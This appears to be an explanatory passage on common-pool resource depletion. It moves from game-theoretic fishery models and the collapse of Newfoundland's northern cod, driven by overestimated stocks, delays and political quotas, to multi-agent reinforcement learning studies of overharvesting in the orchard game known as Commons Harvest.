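Akao and Sorger (2012) point out that the stock in this model still settles at a positive level, though a lower one than if the users cooperated. The stock survives because the growth formula guarantees it. With a = 0.5, a stock at 1% of capacity grows tenfold in one step, and a stock at 0.01% grows a hundredfold, which few real populations could match. *Extinction in common property resource models* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) considers a model in which extinction is possible, and finds that the stock survives only if its growth rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of users and how heavily they discount the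 future.

Adding users doesn't always drive the stock toward zero. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, studied one population that helps restore a resource and several "greedy" ones, whose leaders each decide how much to extract. They found an equilibrium in which the resource survives. Its level falls as the number of greedy populations grows, but in some cases it stays above zero however many there are. This can happen when the resource holds up until total extraction reaches a limit and then collapses, which gives each leader a reason to stop at the limit. The same game also has infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is gone. In these, no leader can save the resource by cutting back alone, because the others already extract too much.

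### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The problem gets its usual name from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture "open to all." A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly +1, because he keeps all the money from its sale. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds another animal, and so does everyone else, until the pasture is ruined. Hardin didn't expect appeals to conscience to work, since people without one would benefit from everyone else's restraint. He proposed private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as remedies.

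Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that economists usually credit the theory to Gordon and to Anthony Scott, and that Hardin mentioned neither. Gordon's model is also more exact than Hardin's, in which herdsmen add animals "without limit." In Gordon's model, boats stop entering the fishery once the stock falls to a level that can be high or low, depending on costs and prices.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected that Hardin had described unmanaged access, not shared ownership. A village that owns a pasture together can turn outsiders away and limit how many animals each household keeps, while nobody controls who uses a pasture that is open to all. The economists Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop had made much the same objection in 1975. They argued that economists had confused common property with open access, although institutions based on common property had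 managed natural resources since prehistoric times.

Hardin later accepted the distinction. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, he attributed inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged commons" and described how some old English pastures escaped it through "stinting," which limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. Hardin and Ostrom still differed over where the rules come from. Hardin's article left the impression that outsiders had to impose them, whereas Ostrom documented many groups that had made and enforced their own.

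Karpoff objects to Hardin's account for another reason. Hardin blamed growing numbers and individual freedom, but Karpoff blames the lack of exclusive rights and argues that competition between even two users can waste much of a fishery's value. The table above supports the point about two users, but it also shows that numbers matter, since going from two owners to five lowers the stock from 400 to 250 tonnes. These owners can already keep everyone else out, but to restore the stock to 550 tonnes, they would also have to limit their own fleets.

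### When sharing does not deplete the stock

Users who share a stock without an agreement don't always overharvest it. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied games like the great fish war in which each user acts in their own interest and considers only the current stock. They found that such users can even leave more fish than the best joint plan would, but their total reward always falls short of what they could have achieved together.

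For example, two users with γ = 0.95 fish the logistic stock at no cost and follow the same rule. If there are at least 696 tonnes before the harvest, each takes half of everything above 600. If there are fewer, each takes as much as possible. A stock of 600 grows by 96, so it returns to 696 at every step and each user catches 48. Including the current catch, that income is worth 48/0.05 = 960 tonnes today. A user who breaks the rule and takes everything gets at most 648 tonnes and nothing afterwards, so neither has a reason to break it.

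The users in this example leave 600 tonnes, while a sole owner with the same γ would leave 434. If they could agree to fish down to 434 and stay there, each one's share would be worth about 1,064 tonnes instead of 960. The rule also fails in a larger group. With four users, each one's share is worth 480 tonnes, but a user who grabs the stock can get as much as 624.

The same two users could also reach an equilibrium in which both strip the stock at the first step, because a user who expects the other to take everything gains nothing by holding back. Patience makes restraint possible, but each user must also expect the other to hold back.

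Agents that share a stock can base their behavior on what others did in the past. Under the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. According to *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, the economist Prajit Dutta extended this result to shared resources in 1995.

Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, calculated how patient the users of a fishery must be. In the model, n identical users follow the most profitable joint plan. If one of them cheats by fishing the stock down, the others notice after one period. From then on, everyone fishes until the last tonne costs as much to catch as it sells for. The cheater keeps the whole gain from cheating, while the whole group shares the later loss. Restraint lasts only if

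n < γ/(1 − γ) × (V − W)/D,

where V is the group's profit per period under restraint, W is its profit per period after restraint breaks down, and D is the cheater's one-time gain.

For a stock that grows by at most 20% per period and is cheap to fish, the largest group that can sustain restraint has 2 users at γ = 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. If the stock can grow by 50%, these numbers roughly double, because the group then loses more growth if restraint breaks down. Higher fishing costs also allow larger groups, since a cheater has less to gain. Unequal costs make the largest group smaller, because a user with cheaper boats can fish the stock down to a level where the others no longer make money. A modest cost advantage can reduce the limit to little more than two users.

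Hannesson thought these numbers fairly encouraging for stocks that stay within the 200-mile zones of a few countries, at least if the countries' costs are similar. Prospects were much worse on the high seas, where boats from any country could join. The calculation also assumes that users can detect cheating. When growth is random, users may mistake a bad year for cheating and punish each other. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, found that threats can improve outcomes in the great fish war, but that repeated or severe cheating limits how much cooperation is possible.

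Sharing alone does not explain why the four users of the shared energy reserve in the first section drew it down. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what would happen if each user maximized only its own service. At γ = 0.95 these users sustained the reserve, and they depleted it only when they gave later service less weight.

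## How managed fisheries collapsed when the stock was misread

A patient owner with sole control of a stock can still deplete it by misjudging how many fish there are. Suppose a manager who doesn't discount looks after the logistic stock from the earlier sections, with K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, and aims for the MSY level of 500 tonnes. The manager should take 20% of the stock each year, which is 100 tonnes at that level. If the manager always counts half the fish that are there, the fleet takes only 10%, and the stock settles at 750 tonnes with a catch of 75, a quarter less than the maximum. If the manager always counts twice as many fish as there are, the fleet takes 40% of the real stock each year. A logistic stock with r = 0.4 can never replace that much, so both the stock and the catch dwindle toward zero.

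### Newfoundland's northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and northeastern Newfoundland. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for the Canadian parliament, puts the usual catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year. Foreign trawlers then helped push the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1978 it had fallen to 139,000. In 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles from its coast. European boats continued to fish beyond that limit, where on average only 3 to 5% of the stock was found.

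Canada chose a more cautious target than the maximum sustainable yield. From 1984 its managers aimed to take about 16% of the fishable stock each year. To set a quota they had to estimate the stock, which they did mainly from the commercial catch rate (the catch for a given amount of fishing effort) and a yearly survey by research ships.

Baird, Bishop and Murphy report in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that the survey always gave a lower estimate of the stock than the other indicator. Government biologists usually settled on a figure midway between the two, although they had no justification for the weights they gave them.

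In 1986 the survey found far more cod than before. The biologists already had reasons to distrust the low survey results from 1984 and 1985, when the bottom water was unusually cold and the survey had also found fewer flatfish, even though boats hardly fished them. These doubts made the 1986 jump easier to believe. In 1987 the biologists estimated that there had been about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over. By 1990 they had cut that estimate to roughly 900,000 tonnes.

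A quota meant to take 16% of the stock takes about 27% if the stock is only 60% of its estimated size. In the logistic example, a manager who kept making an error of that size would reduce the stock from 500 tonnes to 167 and the yearly catch from 100 tonnes to 56.

The table gives Emery's figures in thousands of tonnes. The catch figures from 1989 onward are provisional. Inshore boats fished mainly in summer with traps, nets and lines, while offshore trawlers targeted cod in winter, when they gathered densely before and during spawning.

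| Year | Quota | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 230 | 113 | 117 | 230 |
| 1984 | 266 | 98 | 135 | 232 |
| 1986 | 266 | 72 | 179 | 251 |
| 1988 | 266 | 101 | 168 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 103 | 151 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 113 | 106 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The inshore catch fell by more than a third between 1982 and 1986, and inshore fishers began to question the state of the stock. But the total catch rose over the same years because the trawlers caught more. In 1990, two years before the fishery closed, the inshore catch was back at 113,000 tonnes, so neither the total catch nor the inshore catch was a clear warning.

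By early 1989, using a new survey and a less subjective method of fitting their model, the biologists had calculated that the target fishing rate now allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which by the same calculations would keep the stock at about its current size. Emery quotes the official aim, to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size." In 1990 an independent panel led by Leslie Harris urged the government to cut the fishing rate immediately. The government accepted most of the panel's advice but did not cut that year's quota further.

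U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, which describes the stock as it stood after 1990, still forecast further growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes. In February 1992 the government cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes, a smaller cut than a scientific panel had called for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Slashes Cod Quota in Fishing Crisis*. New estimates that year put the spawning stock at 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, compared with about 400,000 four years earlier. The minister closed the fishery on July 2.

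### After the closure

The closure was supposed to last two years, and it put some 30,000 to 40,000 people out of work. Hutchings (2022) recalls in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* that the minister's press release included a graph in which the spawning stock grew about tenfold by 1994. Government scientists had criticized the forecast at a meeting before the announcement, but by then the graph was already in the minister's briefing material.

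The cod stock kept shrinking until 1995. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, survey estimates of offshore cod were still below 2% of their 1980s levels more than a decade after the closure. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years. *The fall and future of Newfoundland's cod fishery* (2000) describes a policy trap in which heavier fishing creates more jobs at first but crashes the stock later, and recovery might take decades even with no fishing.

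Fisheries and Oceans Canada lifted the northern cod moratorium in 2024. Its *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 in 2024. Canadian rules class a stock as healthy above 80% of its MSY level and as critical below 40%. The assessment gives northern cod a 70% chance of being healthy. Its central estimate is about 91% of the MSY level, so the stock may still be slightly depleted in the sense used here.

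The MSY level is also an estimate, and it has fallen. The 2026 figures imply a level of roughly 600,000 tonnes of spawning fish, whereas managers in the late 1970s hoped to rebuild the spawning stock to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. The department acknowledges that repeated downward revisions have made the stock's status improve faster than its tonnage. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* attributes the new status largely to such changes. They can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated tonnage rose by 60% in two years within a single assessment.

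The government has raised the yearly quota to 59,000 tonnes (Forward, 2026, *In cod we trust*), which is less than a quarter of the 1988 quota. Neighboring stocks have done worse. In 2025, cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence were at 30% of the upper limit of the critical zone (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026). Cod off Newfoundland's south coast, the stock in which Perälä and colleagues found an Allee effect, are at their lowest level on record (Fagan, 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*).

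### Overfishing or cold water

When the government closed the northern cod fishery, it blamed mainly ecological factors, above all unusually cold water in 1991. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers instead attributed the collapse to overfishing in *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?* (1994). The surface water was cold in 1991, but the deeper water was not exceptionally cold. Hutchings also points out that the cod had lived through longer cold periods in the nineteenth century, when the stock was far larger, without an obvious collapse.

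Two other papers by the same group support this view. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman compared 20 cod stocks and found very high fishing mortality in the years before the collapses. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?* they detected no shortage of young fish in six Canadian stocks, although their data would almost certainly have revealed a 20% drop.

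The current official model still includes a surge in natural deaths. Its natural mortality rate for cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, when only about 8% of fish would have survived a year even without fishing. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, questioned an earlier analysis that had also found a surge, because that analysis assumed that survey errors for fish of different ages in the same year were independent. That assumption looks doubtful, because Baird and colleagues found that the 1986 survey was too high for every age group and the 1984 and 1985 surveys were too low for every age group.

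Overfishing and natural deaths may both have contributed to the collapse. Any surge in natural deaths would have hit a stock that fishing had already reduced, and the mistaken estimates had let the fleet take far more fish than managers intended.

### Catch rates that hide a decline

A catch rate is a good measure of a stock only if it falls in proportion to the stock. It often falls more slowly, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability.

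Suppose 1,000 tonnes of fish are spread evenly over 100 square kilometers, 10 tonnes in each, and a boat fishing there catches one tonne a day. The stock then halves, and the remaining 500 tonnes gather in 50 square kilometers. Each occupied square kilometer still holds 10 tonnes, so the boat, which finds the fish with an echo sounder, still catches one tonne a day. A research ship that samples the whole 100 square kilometers at random would find that the average density had fallen from 10 tonnes per square kilometer to 5. More boats fishing in the occupied half would all report the same catch rate, which would make a manager who relies on catch rates more confident that the stock had not shrunk.

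Hyperstability can make a safe harvest rule dangerous. A manager who takes 20% of the logistic stock each year normally cuts the quota as the stock shrinks. But if the catch rate stays level during the decline, the stock estimate does too, and the quota remains at 100 tonnes. The manager believes the harvest is a constant share of the stock but is taking a fixed quota, the policy that made so many of QuantEcon's simulated fisheries collapse.

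Partial hyperstability is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the catch rate rises with the square root of the stock, and the manager's estimate is correct at 500 tonnes. The quota is then

100 × √(S/500).

When the stock is at 250 tonnes, the quota is 71 tonnes and growth is 75, so the stock slowly recovers. At 125 tonnes, the quota is 50 and growth is only 44, so the stock shrinks. The threshold between recovery and decline is about 191 tonnes, and it exists only because of the manager's error.

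Northern cod are a well-known example, although the evidence is mixed. George Rose and David Kulka reported in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999) that catch rates rose as the stock declined, because the remaining fish crowded together. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, concluded that the fish had moved south in the early 1990s. The alternative explanation was that fleets had fished out one local group after another, which would also have changed where cod were found.

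The catch-rate index also contributed to the overestimates of the mid-1980s. It more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The stock was growing in those years, but Baird and colleagues attribute part of the increase in the index to a fleet that was becoming more efficient. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-estimates the stock from the research surveys alone. It concludes that catch rates contributed to overestimates in some years, but finds no evidence that assuming the wrong relationship between catch rate and stock was a significant factor in the collapse.

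### The delay before a loss becomes visible

Overfishing removes spawning fish whose offspring would not be caught for years. The official biomass figures for northern cod covered fish aged three and over, and most spawning fish were at least seven. Too few spawners in one year therefore meant a smaller fishable stock about three years later and fewer spawners about seven years later. The generations born in 1983 and 1984 were among the weakest in a 28-year record, and the stock declined as they reached fishable age. By then the quota was at its highest level since Canada took control.

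Delay can destroy a stock even if every measurement is exact. Suppose a manager takes 20% of a logistically growing stock each year but must rely on a count several years old. The stock has been steady at 500 tonnes when an unusually cold winter kills 200 tonnes, leaving 300. With an up-to-date count, the manager would cut the quota to 60 tonnes. The stock's natural growth of 84 tonnes would then exceed the catch, and it would begin to recover.

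If the count is five years old, the quota stays at 100 tonnes for five more years and the stock falls to 185 tonnes. The manager then starts cutting the quota just in time, and the stock recovers slowly. If the count is eight years old, only 29 tonnes are left when the manager first cuts the quota. The new quota of 60 tonnes is more than the whole stock, and the fleet, which caught 100 tonnes in each of the first eight years, takes the last fish in the ninth.

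Random survey errors lengthen the delay, because a manager has to wait for several low readings before taking them seriously. One low survey may only mean that the fish were somewhere else that year. Biologists discounted the low cod surveys of 1984 and 1985 for roughly this reason, and later analysis confirmed that those two surveys had been too low.

### Choosing the estimate that is too high

Unbiased estimates can still lead to overfishing if a manager acts on the highest of several. Suppose ten fishing grounds can each sustain a catch of 100 tonnes a year. A manager has one estimate for each ground, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 30 tonnes, and sends the fleet to the ground with the highest estimate. The highest of ten such estimates averages about 146 tonnes, so the manager sets a quota that is about 46% too high on average.

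The same thing happens with several estimates of a single stock. A minister who receives two independent estimates of this quality and always acts on the higher one overestimates the stock by about 17 tonnes on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006): the option that looks best is likely to have been overestimated.

The remedy is to move each estimate toward the average before choosing. How far to move it depends on how much of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences between the grounds. If the grounds' true yields varied as much as the errors do, the best guess for each ground would be halfway between its own estimate and the average of all ten.

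Before 1988, the cod biologists' criteria for the best-fitting model usually pointed to different answers, which left room for judgment. They did not simply choose the highest figure, but they judged the high survey of 1986 less strictly than the low ones before it. Because the record was so short, that one survey strongly influenced the result. The Government of Canada's *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic* found that assessments had generally overestimated potential catches, and attributed this partly to weaknesses in method. Selection is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the other errors.

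Maximizing the harvest also removes the margin that would absorb a mistake. In 1989 the minister chose a quota that was expected to hold the stock steady. If that forecast was as likely to be too high as too low, the stock had about an even chance of shrinking.

### The investment ratchet

Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters described a slower process in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993). A run of good years encourages people to invest in boats and processing plants. When conditions return to normal, the industry has too much capacity and too many workers, and it asks the government for help. The government pays subsidies or allows larger catches, so the boats stay, and the next run of good years adds more boats. They called this a ratchet because investment grows unchecked in good years and there is strong pressure not to reduce it afterward.

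The open-access model from the previous section shows how much damage this can do. With r = 0.4, the fleet settles at 36 boats and the stock at 100 tonnes. If a run of good years raises r to 0.5, the fleet grows to 45 boats and the stock stays at 100. When r returns to 0.4, those 45 boats take 45% of the stock each year, more than it can replace at any size. If subsidies keep every boat fishing, the stock goes to zero.

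A sole owner in the same model has much more room for error, running 18 boats in normal conditions and about 22 in the good years. Keeping all 22 after the good years ended would still leave 450 tonnes of fish. So the ratchet is most dangerous where a fleet is already close to the limit.

The new 200-mile limit set off a wave of borrowing and building in the northern cod fishery. In 1982 a government task force predicted that the Canadian quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but it never exceeded 266,000. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) notes that Canada subsidized the new national fleet. Early in the expansion, according to a document on the website of the fishers' union (FFAW, 2024), fishers were already using more cod traps than at the historical peak of about 4,000, and trawler owners had begun fishing northern cod in winter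 with federal incentives. By 1989 a quota cut to 125,000 tonnes would have left many of these boats and plants idle.

### Critics of the maximum sustainable yield

Maximum sustained yield may be an unsafe target even when the stock is estimated well. In *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin wrote that the concept "advocated yields too high." He argued that heavy fishing leaves a population with few old fish, so a few poor years for young fish can cause it to collapse. Fisheries also can't take the maximum from every species at once when some species eat others, and the largest catch may not be the most valuable to society.

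Larkin also warned that what managers treat as one stock may consist of several populations, some less productive than others. Suppose the 1,000-tonne stock is two populations of 500 tonnes each, one with r = 0.6 and the other with r = 0.2. The average is 0.4, so a manager who sees a single stock takes 20% a year. The slower population can't replace that much and disappears. The faster one settles at 333 tonnes and yields 67 tonnes a year. Fishing each population at its own best rate would have yielded 100 tonnes a year. Northern cod have this kind of structure, with several groups that spawn on different offshore banks.

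The historian Carmel Finley argued in *All the Fish in the Sea* (2011) that maximum sustainable yield was political from the beginning. The US State Department adopted it as policy in 1949, five years before Schaefer published his equations. American officials wanted to prevent foreign governments from closing the waters off Latin America to American tuna boats. Under their doctrine, a country could restrict fishing only after scientists had shown that boats were taking more than the maximum, so the boats kept fishing in the meantime.

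The concept's history matters here because a rule that requires proof of overfishing lets fishing continue when the evidence about the stock is unclear. That history doesn't make the logistic equations wrong. Larkin's criticism explains less about northern cod in the 1980s, because Canada's target was below the maximum and the fleet exceeded that target by accident.

### Do assessments still overstate fish stocks?

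Graham Edgar and colleagues, in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), compared estimates for 230 fisheries with later assessments of the same years. For overfished stocks, the earlier estimates were generally too high, and reported recoveries were often wrong. After allowing for this bias, the researchers calculated that 85% more stocks had probably collapsed than currently recognized. They defined collapse as falling below 10% of the largest stock on record.

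Assessment scientists run the same kind of comparison on their own models and call it retrospective analysis. The error can go in either direction. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) reports that the department's model had been underestimating the spawning stock. The following year the department made its estimates more stable by leaving out recent data from tagged fish. Fishers had been returning fewer tags than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

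Later estimates can also be wrong, because they come from other models that often share many of the same assumptions. Sorting stocks by their latest estimates can also exaggerate the bias, because a stock whose latest estimate happens to be too low is more likely to count as overfished, and its earlier estimates then look too high. The evidence that assessments overestimate the most depleted stocks is still worrying, because those stocks have the least room for error.

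### Which mechanisms need fish

Hyperstability can occur outside fisheries too, in any agent that judges its stock by its own harvest and keeps harvesting wherever the stock is densest. Engagement metrics, for example, can rise while users' interest falls. When a harvest reduces reward only many steps later, an agent with perfect measurements can still overharvest if those measurements arrive too late. An optimizer that chooses the best-looking of several noisy options also tends to pick one it has overestimated, and the expected error grows with the number of options it compares.

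The investment ratchet requires harvesting capacity to be easier to add than to remove. In fisheries, that usually involves debts, jobs and a government that wants to protect them. A program with a fixed set of actions has no such investments, so the ratchet does not apply to it. Schooling, late maturity and the loss of capelin are specific to cod, although other stocks may have their own equivalents.

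Politics also limits what better measurement can achieve. By 1989 the biologists had corrected most of their error, but the minister still set a quota nearly twice what the target rate allowed.

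## How trial-and-error learners discover overharvesting

The managers of the northern cod had surveys and a model of how the stock grew. An RL agent often starts with neither, so it has to harvest to learn how much each harvest reduces later ones. Research on this problem began with the simulated orchard from the first section.

### The orchard experiment

The orchard is a grid of squares, some of which can hold an apple. An agent collects an apple by walking onto it. An empty site regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

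| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Each game, which RL researchers call an episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and then the orchard returns to its starting state. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but firing it takes a little time, and the agent it hits can't harvest while removed.

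Each agent learned separately by deep Q-learning. In this method, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, b),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The agents had a γ of 0.99. They usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes chose at random, on every step at first and on one step in ten by the end.

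An individual agent's reward is a poor guide to the state of a shared stock, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures for the whole group. Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone collects the same amount. Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest scores about 500, and a group that strips the orchard at an even pace by step 500 scores about 250. Sustainability can mislead, because a group that waited until the final steps and then took everything would score very high.

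An agent trained alone in a small orchard, where moving at random was sometimes enough to eat every apple. Its harvest rose steadily during training, and its final route was close to the best possible.

In a larger orchard, the groups' harvests did not rise steadily. At first the agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its highest level. The agents then learned to head for dense clusters of apples and to stop wasting time on the beam. From about the 900th game, they harvested so fast that the orchard was bare roughly halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

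Harvests began to recover around the 1,500th game. When apples were scarce, agents learned to tag a rival and eat the apples it would have taken. Over time they also did this when apples were more plentiful. With some agents always in time-out, fewer harvested at once and the apples had time to regrow. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their starting levels, while peace kept falling. In a version without the tagging beam, groups often still emptied the orchard late in training. The recovery therefore depended heavily on agents removing one another, and is weak evidence that they had learned to hold back.

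### One agent with the power to exclude

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to drive the others out of one part of the orchard and kept a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven depleted most of the rest. The agent with the beam roamed over a smaller area than they did and collected more apples.

All twelve agents used the same learning algorithm, so the difference came from control over access. An agent that can keep others out can later collect the apples it leaves unpicked, much like the sole owner in the earlier sections.

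Exclusion also made harvests less equal. When every agent had a beam and walls divided the orchard into rooms, inequality was greatest where each room had a single entrance that was easy to guard. The agent that first learned to guard a room collected far more than the rest. Its lead faded when the rooms were equally productive, but the others never caught up when one room had denser apples.

Perolat and colleagues also mixed agents that had learned to use the beam with agents that had not, to estimate how much an agent gained by using it. After 3,000 games, an agent collected more if it used the beam, whatever the others did, so all of them would use it if each could choose. But the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it, so the agents fought more than was best for the group.

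### Skill arrives before restraint

The groups did well at first because unskilled harvesters leave most apples uneaten. Agents quickly learn to find apples because each one brings an immediate reward. Sparing an apple pays off later, and only for an agent that can find its way back to eat what has regrown.

The regrowth table shows how much a lone agent gains by waiting. In a patch with one apple left and twelve empty sites within range, each site has a 1% chance of regrowing its apple at every step, so at least one apple reappears in about 11% of steps. Eating the last apple brings a reward of 1 and kills the patch, while sparing it and eating only the new ones is worth about 11 apples today at γ = 0.99. A lone agent would spare the last apple at any γ above about 0.90, so discounting did not empty these patches.

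When other agents are present, sparing the apple yields more reward than eating it only if the chance that one of them eats it is below about 9% per step. This is true even if the agent that spared it gets all the new apples until then. The chance may stay below that limit when rivals wander at random, but it may not once they have learned to head straight for apples. Sparing the apple could therefore be the better choice early in training but not a few hundred games later, even though neither the orchard nor the agent's own reward has changed.

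Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each outcome. Perolat and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the other agents are learning too. An agent's estimates from playing against unskilled rivals become outdated as those rivals improve, and its own improvement does the same to their estimates.

Exploration can also destroy a patch by accident. An agent that has learned to wait beside a patch's last apple may still pick one of its eight actions at random on a tenth of its steps. If one of those actions would take it onto the apple, it has about a 47% chance of eating it within fifty steps. It could wait farther away, but then it would take longer to reach new apples.

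### Crediting a delayed loss to one action

An agent that overharvests must also work out which of its actions caused the later shortage. In the logistic fishery with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 tonnes, suppose an agent catches ten extra tonnes, leaving 290 instead of 300. It sees the gain immediately, but the next year's stock is only about 12 tonnes smaller. If the stock also varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 30 tonnes, the agent needs more than fifty years of data on each catch size before the difference is twice its standard error.

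Q-learning adds another delay. It updates each estimate using the estimate for the next situation, so in the simplest version, the effect of a collapse moves back only one step each time the agent repeats the sequence. The fleet in the first section that took 110 tonnes a year emptied its fishery in the fortieth year. A simple Q-learner might need about forty such collapses before they affected its estimate for the first year. Deep Q-learning shortens this delay by storing past experience and training on it repeatedly.

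Sharing a resource makes it even harder for an agent to find out why it ran out. In the orchard, an agent sees only 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side, so it may not see a patch die. If it returns to bare ground, it can't tell whether the last apple it took mattered or a rival ate the rest.

The lone agent in the small orchard became skilled at harvesting before the losses from overharvesting appeared, but this did not ruin its harvest. A spared apple there brings a benefit within about nine steps on average, and no other agent can take it. Trial and error is a larger problem when a stock regrows slowly or when other agents take most of what one agent spares.

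### Later versions of the game

Recovery after depletion depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the fall and recovery with deep Q-learning. They then trained agents on the same reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that learns only from recent behavior. These agents depleted the orchard and never recovered, however long the researchers trained them and whichever settings they tried.

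Caftory and colleagues suggest a reason. Once every PPO agent is harvesting greedily, all its new experience comes from stripped orchards, and it has discarded its experience of healthy ones. A deep Q-learner still trains on some of its older experience. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately by giving PPO agents a memory of past experience and changing nothing else.

The orchard has also become a standard test called Commons Harvest. Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners, includes three versions of it. The Open version has no rooms to defend, while the Closed version has rooms of apples that a single agent can guard. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the third version, Partnership, in which guarding a room takes two agents. Each must trust its partner to guard one door and not to overharvest the apples inside.

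Some early scores do not fit a purely economic explanation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compared agents rewarded for their own harvest with agents rewarded for the group's, using versions of the same three algorithms. In the Closed environment, agents rewarded for their own harvest scored 51, 53 and 99 when they played among themselves, while those rewarded for the group's harvest scored 17, 28 and 26.

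A shared reward removes the conflict of interest, so incentives alone would predict the opposite result. The result is probably partly due to how agents receive credit: an agent that guards its own room and earns only its own apples can learn how its restraint affects its reward, while an agent with a shared reward is also credited for apples that others eat elsewhere. The scores can't confirm this explanation, and results in Open were mixed, with the shared reward ahead in one test and behind in another.

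In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven PPO agents on Commons Harvest. With no added concern for others, the agents stripped patches early. A training method that also credited actions for others' gains doubled the total harvest, and its agents ate their apples four times as late in the game on average. A game has 1,000 steps, so the ordinary agents must have eaten their apples before step 250 on average.

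In the same study, a control group of agents received an extra reward based only on the apples they themselves had recently collected. These agents scored highest on a measure that combines the size of the harvest with how evenly it is shared. Changing how an agent's own reward enters training can therefore affect the outcome a good deal, even if it gives the agent no reason to care about the others.

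Newer sustainability scores are not always comparable with the original ones. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that its training method had the largest harvest and the highest "Sustainability Index" of the three methods compared. That index is the total harvest multiplied by equality. It does not account for when agents eat their apples, so it measures something different from the sustainability score in the 2017 experiment.

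### When the stock does not come back

The resets between games make it easy to overlook the damage done during learning. Between about the 900th and 1,500th games, the groups received roughly 600 new orchards while their harvests were low or falling. In deployment, they would not have received a new orchard after emptying the first. Every action would then have brought a reward of zero, so the agents would have had nothing from which to learn restraint. The later recovery occurred in training with replacements, so it is weak evidence of whether the same agents could manage a single stock.

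Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, removed the resets and simulated thousands of agents in a large grid for a million steps. The agents had no reward to maximize. Those that ate enough reproduced and passed on slightly altered neural networks, and those that ran out of energy died.

Food and population both collapsed in three of the five runs. In one surviving run that the researchers analyzed in detail, the population grew until it had eaten nearly all the food, and more sustainable ways of foraging then spread. Of 50 evolved agents the researchers tested alone, nine ate less readily where food was abundant and stayed near it instead. Average consumption rose when the agents could reproduce and newcomers arrived, but the group's consumption later slowed again.

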